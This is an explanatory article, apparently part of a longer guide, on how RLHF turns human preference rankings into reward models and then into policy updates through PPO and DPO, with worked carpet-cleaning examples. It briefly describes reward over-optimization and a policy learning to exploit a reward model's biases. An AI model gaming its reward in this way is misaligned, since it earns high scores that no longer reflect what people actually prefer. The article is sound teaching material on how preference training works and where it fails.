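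Raters only ranked replies to the same prompt, so the loss doesn't directly compare scores across prompts. If an answer about carpet scores 1.0 and a sonnet scores 0.5, no rater has judged the carpet answer better than the sonnet.

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together, a single pass through the data made the reward model overfit, meaning that it fitted its training examples at the expense of new ones. A reply in a ranking of nine appears in eight comparisons, so the model was training on the same text up to eight times. The researchers solved this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt at once, which also let the model score each reply only once.

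### How little the rankings contain

We can put an upper limit on the information in all this work. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Nine replies can go in 9! = 362,880 orders, so choosing one order gives at most log₂(362,880), or about 18.5 bits.

| Replies ranked | Pairs | Possible orders | Most information in one ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
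| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| 9 | 36 | 362,880 | 18.5 bits |

The 36 pairs carry fewer than 36 bits because many follow from the others. If a rater prefers the salt to the soda water and the soda water to the bleach, we already know that the rater prefers the salt to the bleach.

If every rater had ranked nine replies for each of 33,000 prompts, the rankings would hold at most about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes. With four replies each, the limit would be 19 kilobytes. These limits assume strict rankings, but allowing ties raises the figure for nine replies only from 18.5 bits per prompt to about 22.8. The real content must have been well below the limit, because raters are inconsistent and some rankings are easy to predict (a fluent answer will nearly always beat gibberish).

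The reward model's 6 billion parameters take up about 12 gigabytes at the 16-bit precision OpenAI used, roughly 160,000 times as much as the rankings. The model can't have learned English, or what bleach does to wool, from so little data. It had to learn such things in pretraining, and it learned from the rankings which of them to count for or against a reply.

In an interview with the podcast Talk RL, Schulman complained about how little of the raters' work was used to train WebGPT, a question-answering system that browsed the web. Raters followed long instructions for each pair of answers, and a comparison might take half an hour, but "you only use one bit of information from this whole process". They also marked the answers for coherence, factual accuracy and other qualities, but training on those marks helped little. Schulman said he had seen the same thing in other projects. He thought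 it should be possible to do better, but that the simple method of training only on which answer raters preferred was "hard to beat".

A few bits of feedback can change a model's behavior a lot if the model already produces good replies some of the time. The base model in the carpet example gives a helpful answer 10% of the time. Writing that answer out would take perhaps a hundred words, but picking it out from the model's other continuations takes only log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, because the model supplies the words. A behavior that turns up once in a million replies takes only about 20 bits to specify, although raters would be very unlikely to see it.

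Schulman similarly said that fine-tuning narrows the range of styles a pretrained model imitates, ideally to the best one. Which style counts as best depends on the instructions to raters, and he expected the typical result to be safe, uncontroversial and "a bit corporate". He also suspected that fine-tuning affects more than style, since a model may represent whether a statement is true and could learn to use that information.

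Later work on the size of updates points to the same conclusion. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, these extra parameters can store the information in a typical fine-tuning dataset, but not in the much larger datasets used for pretraining. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to a widely used training library, explains that reinforcement learning needs especially little capacity because common algorithms extract roughly one bit of information per episode, which is one attempt by the model and its reward.

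This doesn't settle how much reinforcement learning can teach. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) sets out the common argument that such a small signal can only bring out behavior the base model already has. Its author still finds the method's success puzzling, since models now receive a single reward, often just success or failure, after writing hundreds of thousands of tokens. The argument is stronger for ChatGPT's manners than for long reasoning. Many people in the pretraining text answer questions politely, so the rankings only had to make the model do so consistently.

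### How often raters agree

When two of InstructGPT's raters compared the same two replies, they agreed 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. OpenAI considered this quite high for such a complex task. In earlier work by Stiennon and colleagues, two researchers judging summaries had agreed about as often (73%).

If every pair had a right answer and raters made mistakes independently, each rater would have to be right about 84% of the time for two raters to agree about 73% of the time, since they agree when both are right or both are wrong (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). The assumption is too simple, because raters may also disagree when neither is mistaken. One may want a short answer about the carpet, and another may want to know why salt works.

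Each judgement carries much less information because raters disagree. If one rater's choice predicts another's only 72.6% of the time, knowing the first choice removes, on average, about 0.15 bits of the one bit of uncertainty about the second. The half hour Schulman mentioned may therefore have yielded even less information than he said.

OpenAI also hired a second group of raters who produced no training data and took no screening test. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened group did. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain this. The second group may have had easier comparisons. They worked only on evaluations, where they compared replies from quite different models, whereas much of the training data consisted of several replies from one model.

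To see whether the reward model had learned the quirks of particular raters, the researchers divided the raters into five groups, trained a reward model on the judgements of four groups, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this with each group as the test. The reward models predicted the preferences of raters in their training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of raters in the test group 69.6% of the time. So the models had mostly learned preferences that the raters shared. But all the raters had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so the test doesn't measure how well the models would predict the preferences of a random member of the public.

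The reward model predicted a rater's choice 72.4% of the time, about as often as another rater would have. The researchers may not have measured the model's accuracy and the agreement between raters on the same comparisons, but a much better model seems unlikely to have been possible with such data. Even a model that was always right would match an individual rater only 84% of the time, under the simple assumption above.

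Later projects have found similar levels of agreement. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) reports 70% agreement between annotators who compared summaries. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.47 among four annotators who compared long answers about documents. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. If the annotators chose each side equally often, a kappa of 0.47 means they agreed on about 73.5% of pairs.

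Schulman told Talk RL that this kind of noise wasn't his main worry, because a large noisy dataset can be as good as a small clean one. If raters choose the better of two replies 70% of the time, a majority of 25 independent raters will choose it 98% of the time. A reward model can average over many pairs that raise the same issue, even though it doesn't get 25 votes on each pair. Averaging doesn't remove errors that most raters share, such as a preference for long answers, and Schulman worried more about those.

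### What one score leaves out

A reply about the carpet might give the right steps in the right order, warn the user about wool, and then suggest finishing with bleach. The rater prefers a plainer reply because it leaves out the bleach. The reward model receives only the two texts and the choice, so this comparison doesn't show whether the rater objected to the bleach, the warning, or the length. Separating these possibilities requires other comparisons, in which bleach appears without a warning about wool and the warning appears without bleach.

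The choice doesn't show how strongly the rater felt either. The gap between two replies' scores reflects how consistently people prefer one, not how much better it is. If two replies differ only by a missing comma and every rater prefers the correct one, the comparisons will push the scores as far apart as if the other reply had given dangerous advice. The ratings from 1 to 7 that InstructGPT's raters gave might have distinguished the two cases, but the reward model's loss didn't use them.

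A single score also combines different reasons for a preference. The RLHF Book lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's psychology and culture and the layout of the screen. Disagreements between raters are averaged out too. If half the raters want short answers and half want long ones, the best-fitting scores for a short and a long answer are equal, just as they would be if nobody cared about length.

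Researchers have tried to recover some of this detail. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) divides their methods by where the detail comes from. People can label each step of a solution, which is common in mathematics, or label parts of a reply, down to single tokens. Researchers can also collect ordinary judgements of whole replies and design the reward model to work out a score for each token. This last method takes no extra time from the raters, but the model infers the token scores and no person has checked them.

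People can also explain in words what is wrong. Scheurer and colleagues had annotators describe the most important shortcoming of a model-written summary of a Reddit post. A language model then wrote five revisions, a model picked the one that best followed the criticism, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions. With up to 5,000 examples, this worked as well as or better than fine-tuning on human-written summaries. Combining written criticism with comparisons worked best. The fine-tuned model wrote 64 summaries, and a reward model trained on comparisons chose the best one. Human evaluators preferred that summary to a human-written one 50.8% of the time.

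The method depends on a model that can act on criticism. In a simple test, Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence. The largest model got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, and the next largest 8.2%. This may partly explain why OpenAI's researchers settled for rankings when they built InstructGPT, though better models have since made written feedback more practical.

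CH-Wang and colleagues measured how much longer it takes to collect the extra detail. Their annotators compared two long answers, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, and ticked boxes to say why. This took 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for the comparison alone. Annotators presumably spend most of a comparison reading and thinking, and by the end they already know which passages were bad. On average they marked 4.7 disliked passages per answer and only 0.5 liked ones.

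The researchers had the model that wrote each answer, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, revise the disliked passages one at a time. Each revision created a new training pair, with the revised version as the winner, so two answers could yield about ten pairs instead of one. They trained the model directly on these pairs, without a separate reward model. Based on human judgments, the trained model scored 1,634 on a chess-style rating scale, compared with 1,465 for a model trained on ordinary comparisons. On the usual chess scale, that gap would mean winning about 73% of the time.

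The number of pairs doesn't account for much of this gain. When the researchers used only one pair for each answer, the original and its final revision, the model still scored 1,612. It seems to have mattered more that the winner in each pair was a real improvement on the loser, and often better than anything the model would have written unprompted. This may also be why Schulman's team got so little from its extra ratings. It tried to learn from the ratings themselves, whereas CH-Wang and colleagues used the annotations to produce better replies. Their study was small, with 277 annotated answers and 40 prompts in the human evaluation, and they don't know whether the method would improve a leading model.

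The annotators rarely marked exactly the same passages. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that the annotators didn't necessarily disagree, because nobody had asked them to mark every fault, and one might well have accepted another's complaints. But these differences make detailed feedback harder to check than a simple choice between two answers.

### Testing a reward model

The reward model stands in for the raters during the rest of training, so developers first check how good it is, usually by measuring how often it gives the better reply the higher score. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the model had to find one good reply among four, so guessing would score 25%. The best model averaged 84.1%.

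That figure isn't comparable with InstructGPT's 72.4%, because Malik and colleagues mostly chose replies that were clearly right or wrong, while InstructGPT's reward model had to predict matters of taste. On prompts with an exact requirement, such as to answer without using the letter "u", the best overall model scored only 66.3%, so it couldn't reliably reward a chatbot for meeting such requirements.

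The prompts in one group, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", had several equally good answers. A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about the same, and both well above "brown". InstructGPT's raters could mark equally good replies as tied, but OpenAI dropped the ties, so its reward model never trained on a pair labeled as equal. It could learn that two replies deserved the same score only from raters choosing differently between them.

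A high score on such a test does not guarantee a good chatbot. Malik and colleagues found their benchmark useful for choosing a reward model for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind ChatGPT, but results could be much worse if the reward model and the chatbot came from different model families. OpenAI avoided this problem with InstructGPT because both models were versions of GPT-3.

Two studies from 2026 found an even looser connection. *R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a reply. Across three benchmarks, the correlation between their accuracy and the quality of the chatbots trained with them was between 0.22 and 0.38, so accuracy accounted for at most about 15% of the variation in quality. On one benchmark, the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.95 when a choice counted as correct only if the reasons for it were also sound. A reward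 model that chooses the right reply for a bad reason, such as its length, will choose wrongly when that reason no longer favors the right reply. The comparison covered a limited set of models, including some that the researchers trained, so the 0.95 may not hold elsewhere.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict what individual users want. Its ranking of reward models correlated only weakly (0.37) with their ranking after PPO training, though two other personalized benchmarks did worse (0.03 and 0.14). All these tests use replies collected in advance, whereas in training a reward model has to score whatever the chatbot writes, and the chatbot changes what it writes in response to the scores.

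## How does a score change the way the model replies?

OpenAI used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) to turn scores into changes in the model's probabilities, because a score, unlike a demonstration, contains no tokens for the model to copy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced the algorithm in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games.

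### One training step

Each training step starts with a prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts from customers, and nobody had to write or rank replies to them. Suppose the program draws the question about wine on a carpet. The policy, which begins as a copy of the SFT model, writes a reply, and the reward model scores it. As before, "Blot it and cover it with salt" scores 1.0 and "Scrub it hard with bleach" scores 0.2.

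The program then subtracts the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from the SFT model:

penalty = β × log (probability the policy gives the reply / probability the SFT model gives it)

For InstructGPT, β was 0.02. If the policy has become three times as likely as the SFT model to write the salt reply, the penalty is 0.02 × log 3, or about 0.02, and the reward falls to 0.98. If the policy has become half as likely as the SFT model to write the bleach reply, the logarithm is negative, so the reward rises slightly to 0.21. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own replies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

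Next, the program compares the reward with a prediction made by a separate network, the value function, from the text so far. InstructGPT's value function had 6 billion parameters and started as a copy of the reward model. If it predicted 0.6 for the carpet question, the salt reply scored 0.38 above the prediction and the bleach reply 0.39 below it. These differences are called advantages. PPO makes the tokens of the salt reply more probable and those of the bleach reply less probable, with a push proportional to the advantage. Without the prediction, the program would make the bleach reply more probable whenever the policy wrote it, because its reward is above zero. Training would then favor the salt reply only if that reply's probability rose faster.

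The value function also helps divide credit among tokens, because it makes a new prediction after each one. It might predict 0.7 after "Scrub it hard with" and 0.2 after "bleach". That drop counts against "bleach", and a setting controls how much it also counts against the words before it.

InstructGPT's training used 512 replies per step and 256,000 in all, which makes 500 steps. Each prompt came up about eight times.

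The three continuations from the first section had probabilities of 60% (more questions), 30% (a curt answer) and 10% (a helpful answer). Suppose they score 0, 1 and 2, and ignore the penalty for now. The average reward is 0.5, so the advantages are −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The average push on each continuation is its probability times its advantage, or −0.30, 0.15 and 0.15. At first the curt answer gains as much as the helpful one, because the policy writes it three times as often. Once the average reward passes 1, the curt answer scores below average and starts to lose probability too.

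### Keeping each update small

Ouyang and colleagues split each batch of 512 replies into eight groups and adjusted the parameters after each group. By the eighth adjustment, the policy differed slightly from the one that had written the replies. Other uses of PPO go through the same batch several times, which widens the difference. Schulman and colleagues found that repeated updates on the same data with the older, simpler method often changed the policy enough to ruin it.

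PPO deals with this by removing the incentive for large changes. For each token, the program computes the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the policy wrote the reply. It then maximizes the average of:

min [ ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ]

Here A is the advantage, and "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end. With ε = 0.2, the value used for InstructGPT, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage. Raising the probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further doesn't. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability improves the objective only down to 0.08. The minimum makes each limit apply in only one direction. If an update for another reply has lowered the token with the positive advantage to 0.05, the formula uses the actual ratio of 0.5, so raising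 the probability again still improves the objective.

In tests on seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. Training without clipping or a penalty averaged −0.39, mainly because one robot ended up much worse than random. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74. The robots' networks were tiny compared with GPT-3, so the exact scores are weak evidence about language models.

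InstructGPT used both clipping and a KL penalty to limit changes to the policy. Clipping compares the policy with its version at the start of the step, while the penalty compares it with the SFT model throughout training. Clipping alone would not stop the policy from ending up far from where it began after 500 small steps in the same direction.

### The full objective

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT to maximize this quantity:

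objective = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E_pretrain[ log π_RL(x) ]

E means an average. In the first average, x is a customer's prompt, y is the policy's reply, r is the reward model's score, and π_RL and π_SFT are the probabilities that the policy and the SFT model give the reply. This average is the reward minus the KL penalty, as in the training step above. In the second average, x is a stretch of GPT-3's pretraining text. The logarithm of the probability that the policy gives this text is the pretraining loss with the sign reversed, so this term keeps training the policy on next-token prediction while it learns to write replies that raters prefer. The term's weight, γ, was 27.8.

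The researchers added the pretraining term because PPO alone made the model worse at some standard tests. The table shows scores for the largest models when the prompt included a few examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO without pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
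| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Adding pretraining text during training recovered most of the losses in these tests but roughly doubled the training time. It recovered less when the prompt had no examples. On DROP without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5 and InstructGPT only 15.2, about the same as the model trained on demonstrations alone.

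Strengthening the KL penalty, a seemingly simpler remedy, didn't work. Even with β a hundred times larger, a small version of the model failed to recover its scores, and its reward dropped sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to replies to customers' prompts, while pretraining text covers nearly everything. The penalty still affected the quality of the replies, which people rated poorly when β was 0 or 2 and most highly when it was about 0.01 to 0.02.

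### One reply at a time

Ouyang and colleagues describe the training as a bandit environment, a name that comes from slot machines. The program presents a prompt, the model replies and receives a reward, and the episode ends. If the prompt is a chat transcript, the reward applies only to the model's next message.

Suppose a user asks how to clean "it" and the chatbot asks what "it" is. The benefit comes one turn later, when the chatbot can give advice for the right material, but by then the training episode has ended. The question earns a good reward only if raters, reading it on its own, prefer it to a guess. The published method therefore doesn't reward a model for how a whole conversation goes. ChatGPT's rankings also covered single messages, so they had the same limit.

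### The ideal result

We can work out exactly what the reward and the KL penalty would produce if training were perfect. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of the RLHF Book's course, derives this result:

new probability = old probability × exp(r / β) / Z

The old probability is the SFT model's, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. As in pretraining, shifting a little probability from one reply to another can't improve the best policy, so r − β log(new probability / old probability) must be the same for every reply. Solving for the new probability gives the formula.

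For the three continuations with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, we multiply 0.6 by 1, 0.3 by 2.72 and 0.1 by 7.39, then divide each result by their total, 2.15.

| β | More questions | Curt answer | Helpful answer | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
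| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

A smaller β gives a higher reward but moves the policy further from where it started. Only the differences between rewards matter, because Z cancels any amount added to all of them.

The last row shows why the penalty is there. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximizing the reward alone makes the distribution collapse. A model that collapsed this way would answer every request for a poem about autumn with the same poem. Korbak and Perez interpret training with the penalty as Bayesian updating, in which the original model supplies the prior probabilities and the reward supplies the evidence.

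When β = 1, the new odds between two replies are the old odds times the raters' odds. For example, if one reply scores 0.8 higher than another, raters prefer it 69% of the time, which is odds of 2.2 to 1. The factor exp(0.8) also multiplies the model's old odds by 2.2.

InstructGPT's β was only 0.02. If one reply scores 0.1 higher than another, raters would prefer it just 52.5% of the time. But 0.1 divided by 0.02 is 5, and exp(5) is about 148, so in the ideal result this slight preference would multiply the reply's probability relative to the other's by 148. InstructGPT presumably stopped well short of this after its 500 steps, but the calculation shows how strongly the objective amplifies small differences in score, including mistaken ones. Raising the score past the point where people still find the replies better is called over-optimization.

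Developers now often drop the penalty when a program can check the result, for example by running code. Lambert explains that rewards checked this way are much less prone to over-optimization than a reward model's scores. He reports that the training recipes for GLM-5 and Moonshot AI's recent Kimi models leave the penalty out. When his own team trained agents to work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team set β to zero.

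### What raters thought of the result

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full GPT-3, with 175 billion. The largest InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons with a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations. These results are from 2022, and OpenAI replaced the models long ago.

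The prompts in this test came from people using early InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results changed little. Raters who had produced no training data had similar preferences to those who had.

The 73.4% shows that, in raters' opinion, the last two stages added a good deal to what demonstrations had taught. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning was responsible, because InstructGPT had also learned from rankings that the SFT model never received, and some other way of using them might have worked equally well.

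### Using comparisons without PPO

The simplest alternative is best-of-n sampling. The model writes n replies to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. If the model gives a helpful answer 10% of the time, 16 replies will include at least one helpful answer 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶), and a good reward model will pick it out. The model's parameters don't change, so nothing can go wrong in training, but the model has to write 16 replies to every question instead of one.

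Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, changes the model but needs no reward model. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) describes its main idea as writing the reward implicitly in terms of the best policy and the SFT model. To do this, we rearrange the formula for the ideal result:

r = β log (new probability / old probability) + β log Z

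If a policy is ideal for some reward, we can read the reward off its probabilities. The loss for training a reward model uses only the difference between two replies' rewards, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels. Substituting the rest into that loss gives the DPO loss, as *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) sets it out:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − β log( π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ) )

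Here y_w is the reply the rater preferred, y_l is the other reply, π is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the SFT model. Suppose the SFT model gives the salt reply and the bleach reply a probability of 5% each, raters prefer the salt reply 69% of the time, and β = 1. The average loss is lowest when the salt reply is 2.2 times as likely as the bleach reply. A reward model trained on the same raters' choices would score the salt reply 0.8 higher than the bleach reply, and ideal reinforcement learning with that score would produce the same ratio of 2.2.

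DPO is much simpler to run than PPO because it needs no value function and the model writes no replies during training. It can also use comparisons between replies that another model wrote. But *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* notes that there is no theoretical guarantee of how much lowering the DPO loss will raise the expected reward.

In the carpet example, the loss can fall even as the preferred salt reply becomes less likely. If training lowers the probability of the salt reply from 5% to 4% and that of the bleach reply from 5% to 1%, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22. The lost probability goes to replies that nobody compared, which may be better or worse. Lambert lists a common remedy of adding the ordinary next-token loss on the preferred reply so that its probability doesn't fall.

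### Why a reward model helps although it adds no information

Training a reward model and then using it for reinforcement learning usually gives better results than DPO, which learns from the comparisons directly. This is surprising because the reward model can't contain more information about the raters' preferences than the comparisons it learned from. The replies that the policy writes during reinforcement learning don't add any either, because no rater sees them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) investigated why the two-stage method does better in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

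They first proved that the two routes should lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, where training finds the exact optimum, the chatbot can represent the ideal policy, and the reward model and the chatbot can represent the same set of preferences. The ratio of 2.2 in the carpet example is a small case of this.

They then tested the prediction on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia language models. They used the DPO loss for both the offline and online versions so that any difference wouldn't come from PPO itself. The offline version trained on the human comparisons. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst as a new pair.

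The online version clearly won, with GPT-4o as the judge. Its advantage stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points when the researchers reduced the number of human comparisons. A round of online training with no new human data also improved a model already trained with offline DPO. The researchers matched the number of training steps, so extra training doesn't explain the difference. The online version also did better on the mathematical objective that both methods are designed to optimize, so the difference isn't explained by a weakness in GPT-4o that only online training exploited.

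Swamy and colleagues looked for evidence against several other explanations. One is that offline training lets the policy move too far from the SFT model, but both versions used the same method to keep it close. Another is that extra pairs make a good policy easier to find even if they contain no new information, but nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely improved the results. To test whether reward models benefit more than policies from varied data, the researchers made a narrow dataset in which every summary came from the SFT model. A round of online training still improved the offline model.

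A more promising clue was that reward models predicted people's preferences more accurately than chatbots did. DPO's formula lets us use a chatbot as a reward model by adding up how much more probable training has made each token of a reply. On new comparisons, chatbots used this way predicted the preferred summary less accurately than an ordinary reward model with the same starting point and training data. They were also worse at choosing the best of n summaries.

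The researchers favor the explanation that judging a summary is easier than writing one, for models as for people. An ordinary reward model only has to recognize whether a finished text is good, but a policy has to choose the first word before the rest exists. Its probability for that word must therefore already reflect how good all the possible continuations are.

If the rule for judging is simple, a network can learn it from fewer comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that score well under that rule, which excludes the many policies that fit the comparisons equally well but follow no simple rule. Swamy and colleagues (2026) conclude in the ICLR version of their paper that this two-stage method needs less data because it searches a smaller set of policies.

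If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this by asking for two-word summaries, which removes most of the difficulty of planning a text. Online training then improved the offline model by about one point at most. In another test, they replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a human-written reference summary. A reward model could predict this score well only if it had learned the reference summaries, and a model that had learned them could write them out. Online training gave no improvement in this test.

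They also checked that judging ordinary summaries was easier than writing them. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose the best of n summaries almost as well as those the same size as the policy, and larger ones did no better.

I find the explanation persuasive for summaries, but the tests leave some doubt. Two words leave little for any method to improve, so a small gain there is weak evidence. The ROUGE-L test is stronger because another pass of offline training raised the score slightly, so the model hadn't reached its limit. If the explanation is right, the gap should also close with enough human comparisons. The experiments showed no sign of this, perhaps because the dataset was far too small. The researchers claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

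### Fresh replies or a fixed set

Whatever the reason, the experiment shows that PPO isn't essential, since the winning version used the DPO loss. Like PPO, that version used a separate reward model and replies from the current policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents online DPO as a compromise between the two older methods.

| Method | Reward model | Value function | New replies during training |
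|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Online DPO | Yes | No | Yes |
| Offline DPO | No | No | No |
| Best-of-n | Yes | No | No training of the policy |

According to the guide, new replies are useful because the policy's replies become less like those in the original comparisons as training changes it. A fixed dataset then provides feedback on text the policy no longer writes. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies in which online methods, which use new replies, often did better than offline methods, which use a fixed dataset, though it argues that offline methods still deserve work.

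Training a model on its own new replies may also help it keep what it already knows. In a study Lambert describes, Chu and colleagues trained a model to navigate with directions such as "north" and tested it with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on the new directions from 80.8% to 91.8%, whereas supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. Shenfeld and colleagues, whom Lambert also cites, found that training on the model's own outputs explained the whole difference in how much the two methods made a model forget. Both studies compare reinforcement learning with training on demonstrations, so they don't settle whether reinforcement learning beats offline DPO.

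*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, found that offline DPO outperformed online DPO, the opposite of the usual result. Offline DPO raised the model's score about 0.6 above the baseline within 200 steps and kept it there, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and varied much more. The study used an external reward model, Skywork, and attributes the difference to the policy learning to exploit that model's biases during online training. Offline training used the scores only once, to label a fixed set of replies. The comparison doesn't isolate this cause, but the explanation fits the previous section's finding that PPO can do much worse with a reward model from a different family. Swamy and colleagues, by contrast, had started their reward model and policy from the same SFT model.

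Asking people to compare the new replies avoids part of this problem, because their judgements do add information. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyzes training that collects preferences on the current model's replies after each update. It proves that when all the replies come from the original model, the number of comparisons needed roughly quadruples each time the remaining error is halved. Training on the current model's replies can need exponentially fewer, because a better model writes good replies more often, and comparisons between good replies help improve it further. OpenAI's repeated rounds of ranking and training for ChatGPT could have had this benefit, though the proof concerns DPO under idealized assumptions.

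The main argument for offline training is that it is less expensive. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that online methods need frequent access to a judge, whether a person or a reward model. As a compromise, it has the current model write a large batch of replies before training begins and mixes the resulting pairs with older data. *OffSeeker* (2026) does something similar for agents that carry out long research tasks, where each attempt is expensive. The SFT model attempts each task several times, and the program pairs the two best attempts with the two worst. This produced about 21,000 pairs for offline DPO, which needed no new attempts from the agent during training.

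## Why does existing text not supply this signal?

Nearly all the methods in the previous section start from people's judgements that one reply is better than another. Collecting those judgements takes time and money, whereas existing text is plentiful and already contains hundreds of millions of conversations. Four separate arguments support the claim that such text can't take the raters' place:

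- Next-token training rewards a model for matching how often people write something, not for how good it is.
- A document contains the reply somebody gave, but no judgement of the replies this model would give.
- Before 2022, people had written very little dialogue in which an AI assistant helps strangers and is clear about its own limits.
- No document lists what this particular model knows.

Better text would answer some of these arguments, but others would hold no matter what people had written.

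### A good assistant is a poor predictor

In the carpet example, a model that matches the text answers helpfully only 10% of the time. Ideally, reinforcement learning with β = 0.5 would raise this to 66%. The table compares these two policies with a model that nearly always continues with more questions.

| Policy | More questions | Curt answer | Helpful answer | Average reward | Average loss on the text |
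|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shares as the text | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Nearly always more questions | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| Trained on rewards (β = 0.5) | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 2.01 |

The policy trained on rewards is by far the most helpful, yet it has the highest loss, which means it predicts the text worse than even the model that hardly ever answers. Most of its loss comes from the 60% of cases in which the text continues with more questions, because the policy assigns them a probability of only 7%. More pretraining text of the same kind would only make the model's estimate of the three shares more accurate.

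Ouyang and colleagues call the next-token objective "misaligned", because predicting the next token of a webpage is a different goal from following instructions helpfully and safely. Schulman told Talk RL that a model trained only on text has no indication whether a question calls for the best possible answer, a joke or a riddle, or whether the person answering knows much about the subject.

Even when OpenAI trained SFT models on its own demonstrations, people's ratings of the models kept improving after the first pass while the loss on new demonstrations rose. Ouyang and colleagues therefore chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score on prompts it hadn't trained on, rather than by its loss. This is a stronger result than the carpet example, where most of the text is unhelpful, because the demonstrations were all meant to be good replies.

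A likely reason is that repeated training makes a model give too much probability to one wording. Suppose contractors begin a reply in one of two equally good ways, each half the time. A model that gives each opening a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69. If further training changes the probabilities to 95% and 5%, the average loss rises to 1.52. The user wouldn't notice a difference in quality, because both openings are equally good.

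### Why better predictors can still chat better

Google's experience with its chatbot Meena seems to contradict all this. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, trained many versions of Meena on social media conversations, varying the number of layers, the architecture and the length of training. Crowdworkers chatted with each version about anything they liked, for 14 to 28 turns. They marked whether each of its replies made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" makes sense after "I love tennis", but it isn't specific, because it would fit dozens of other remarks. The researchers averaged the percentages of sensible and specific replies into a single score.

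They compared these scores with each version's perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss per token. The best version had a perplexity of 10.2, which means its predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Versions with lower perplexity scored better, and differences in perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in the scores. This surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had found that automatic measures were poor guides to what people thought of a chatbot.

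The two results are compatible because a model's loss has two parts:

average loss = unpredictability of the text + mismatch between the model and the text

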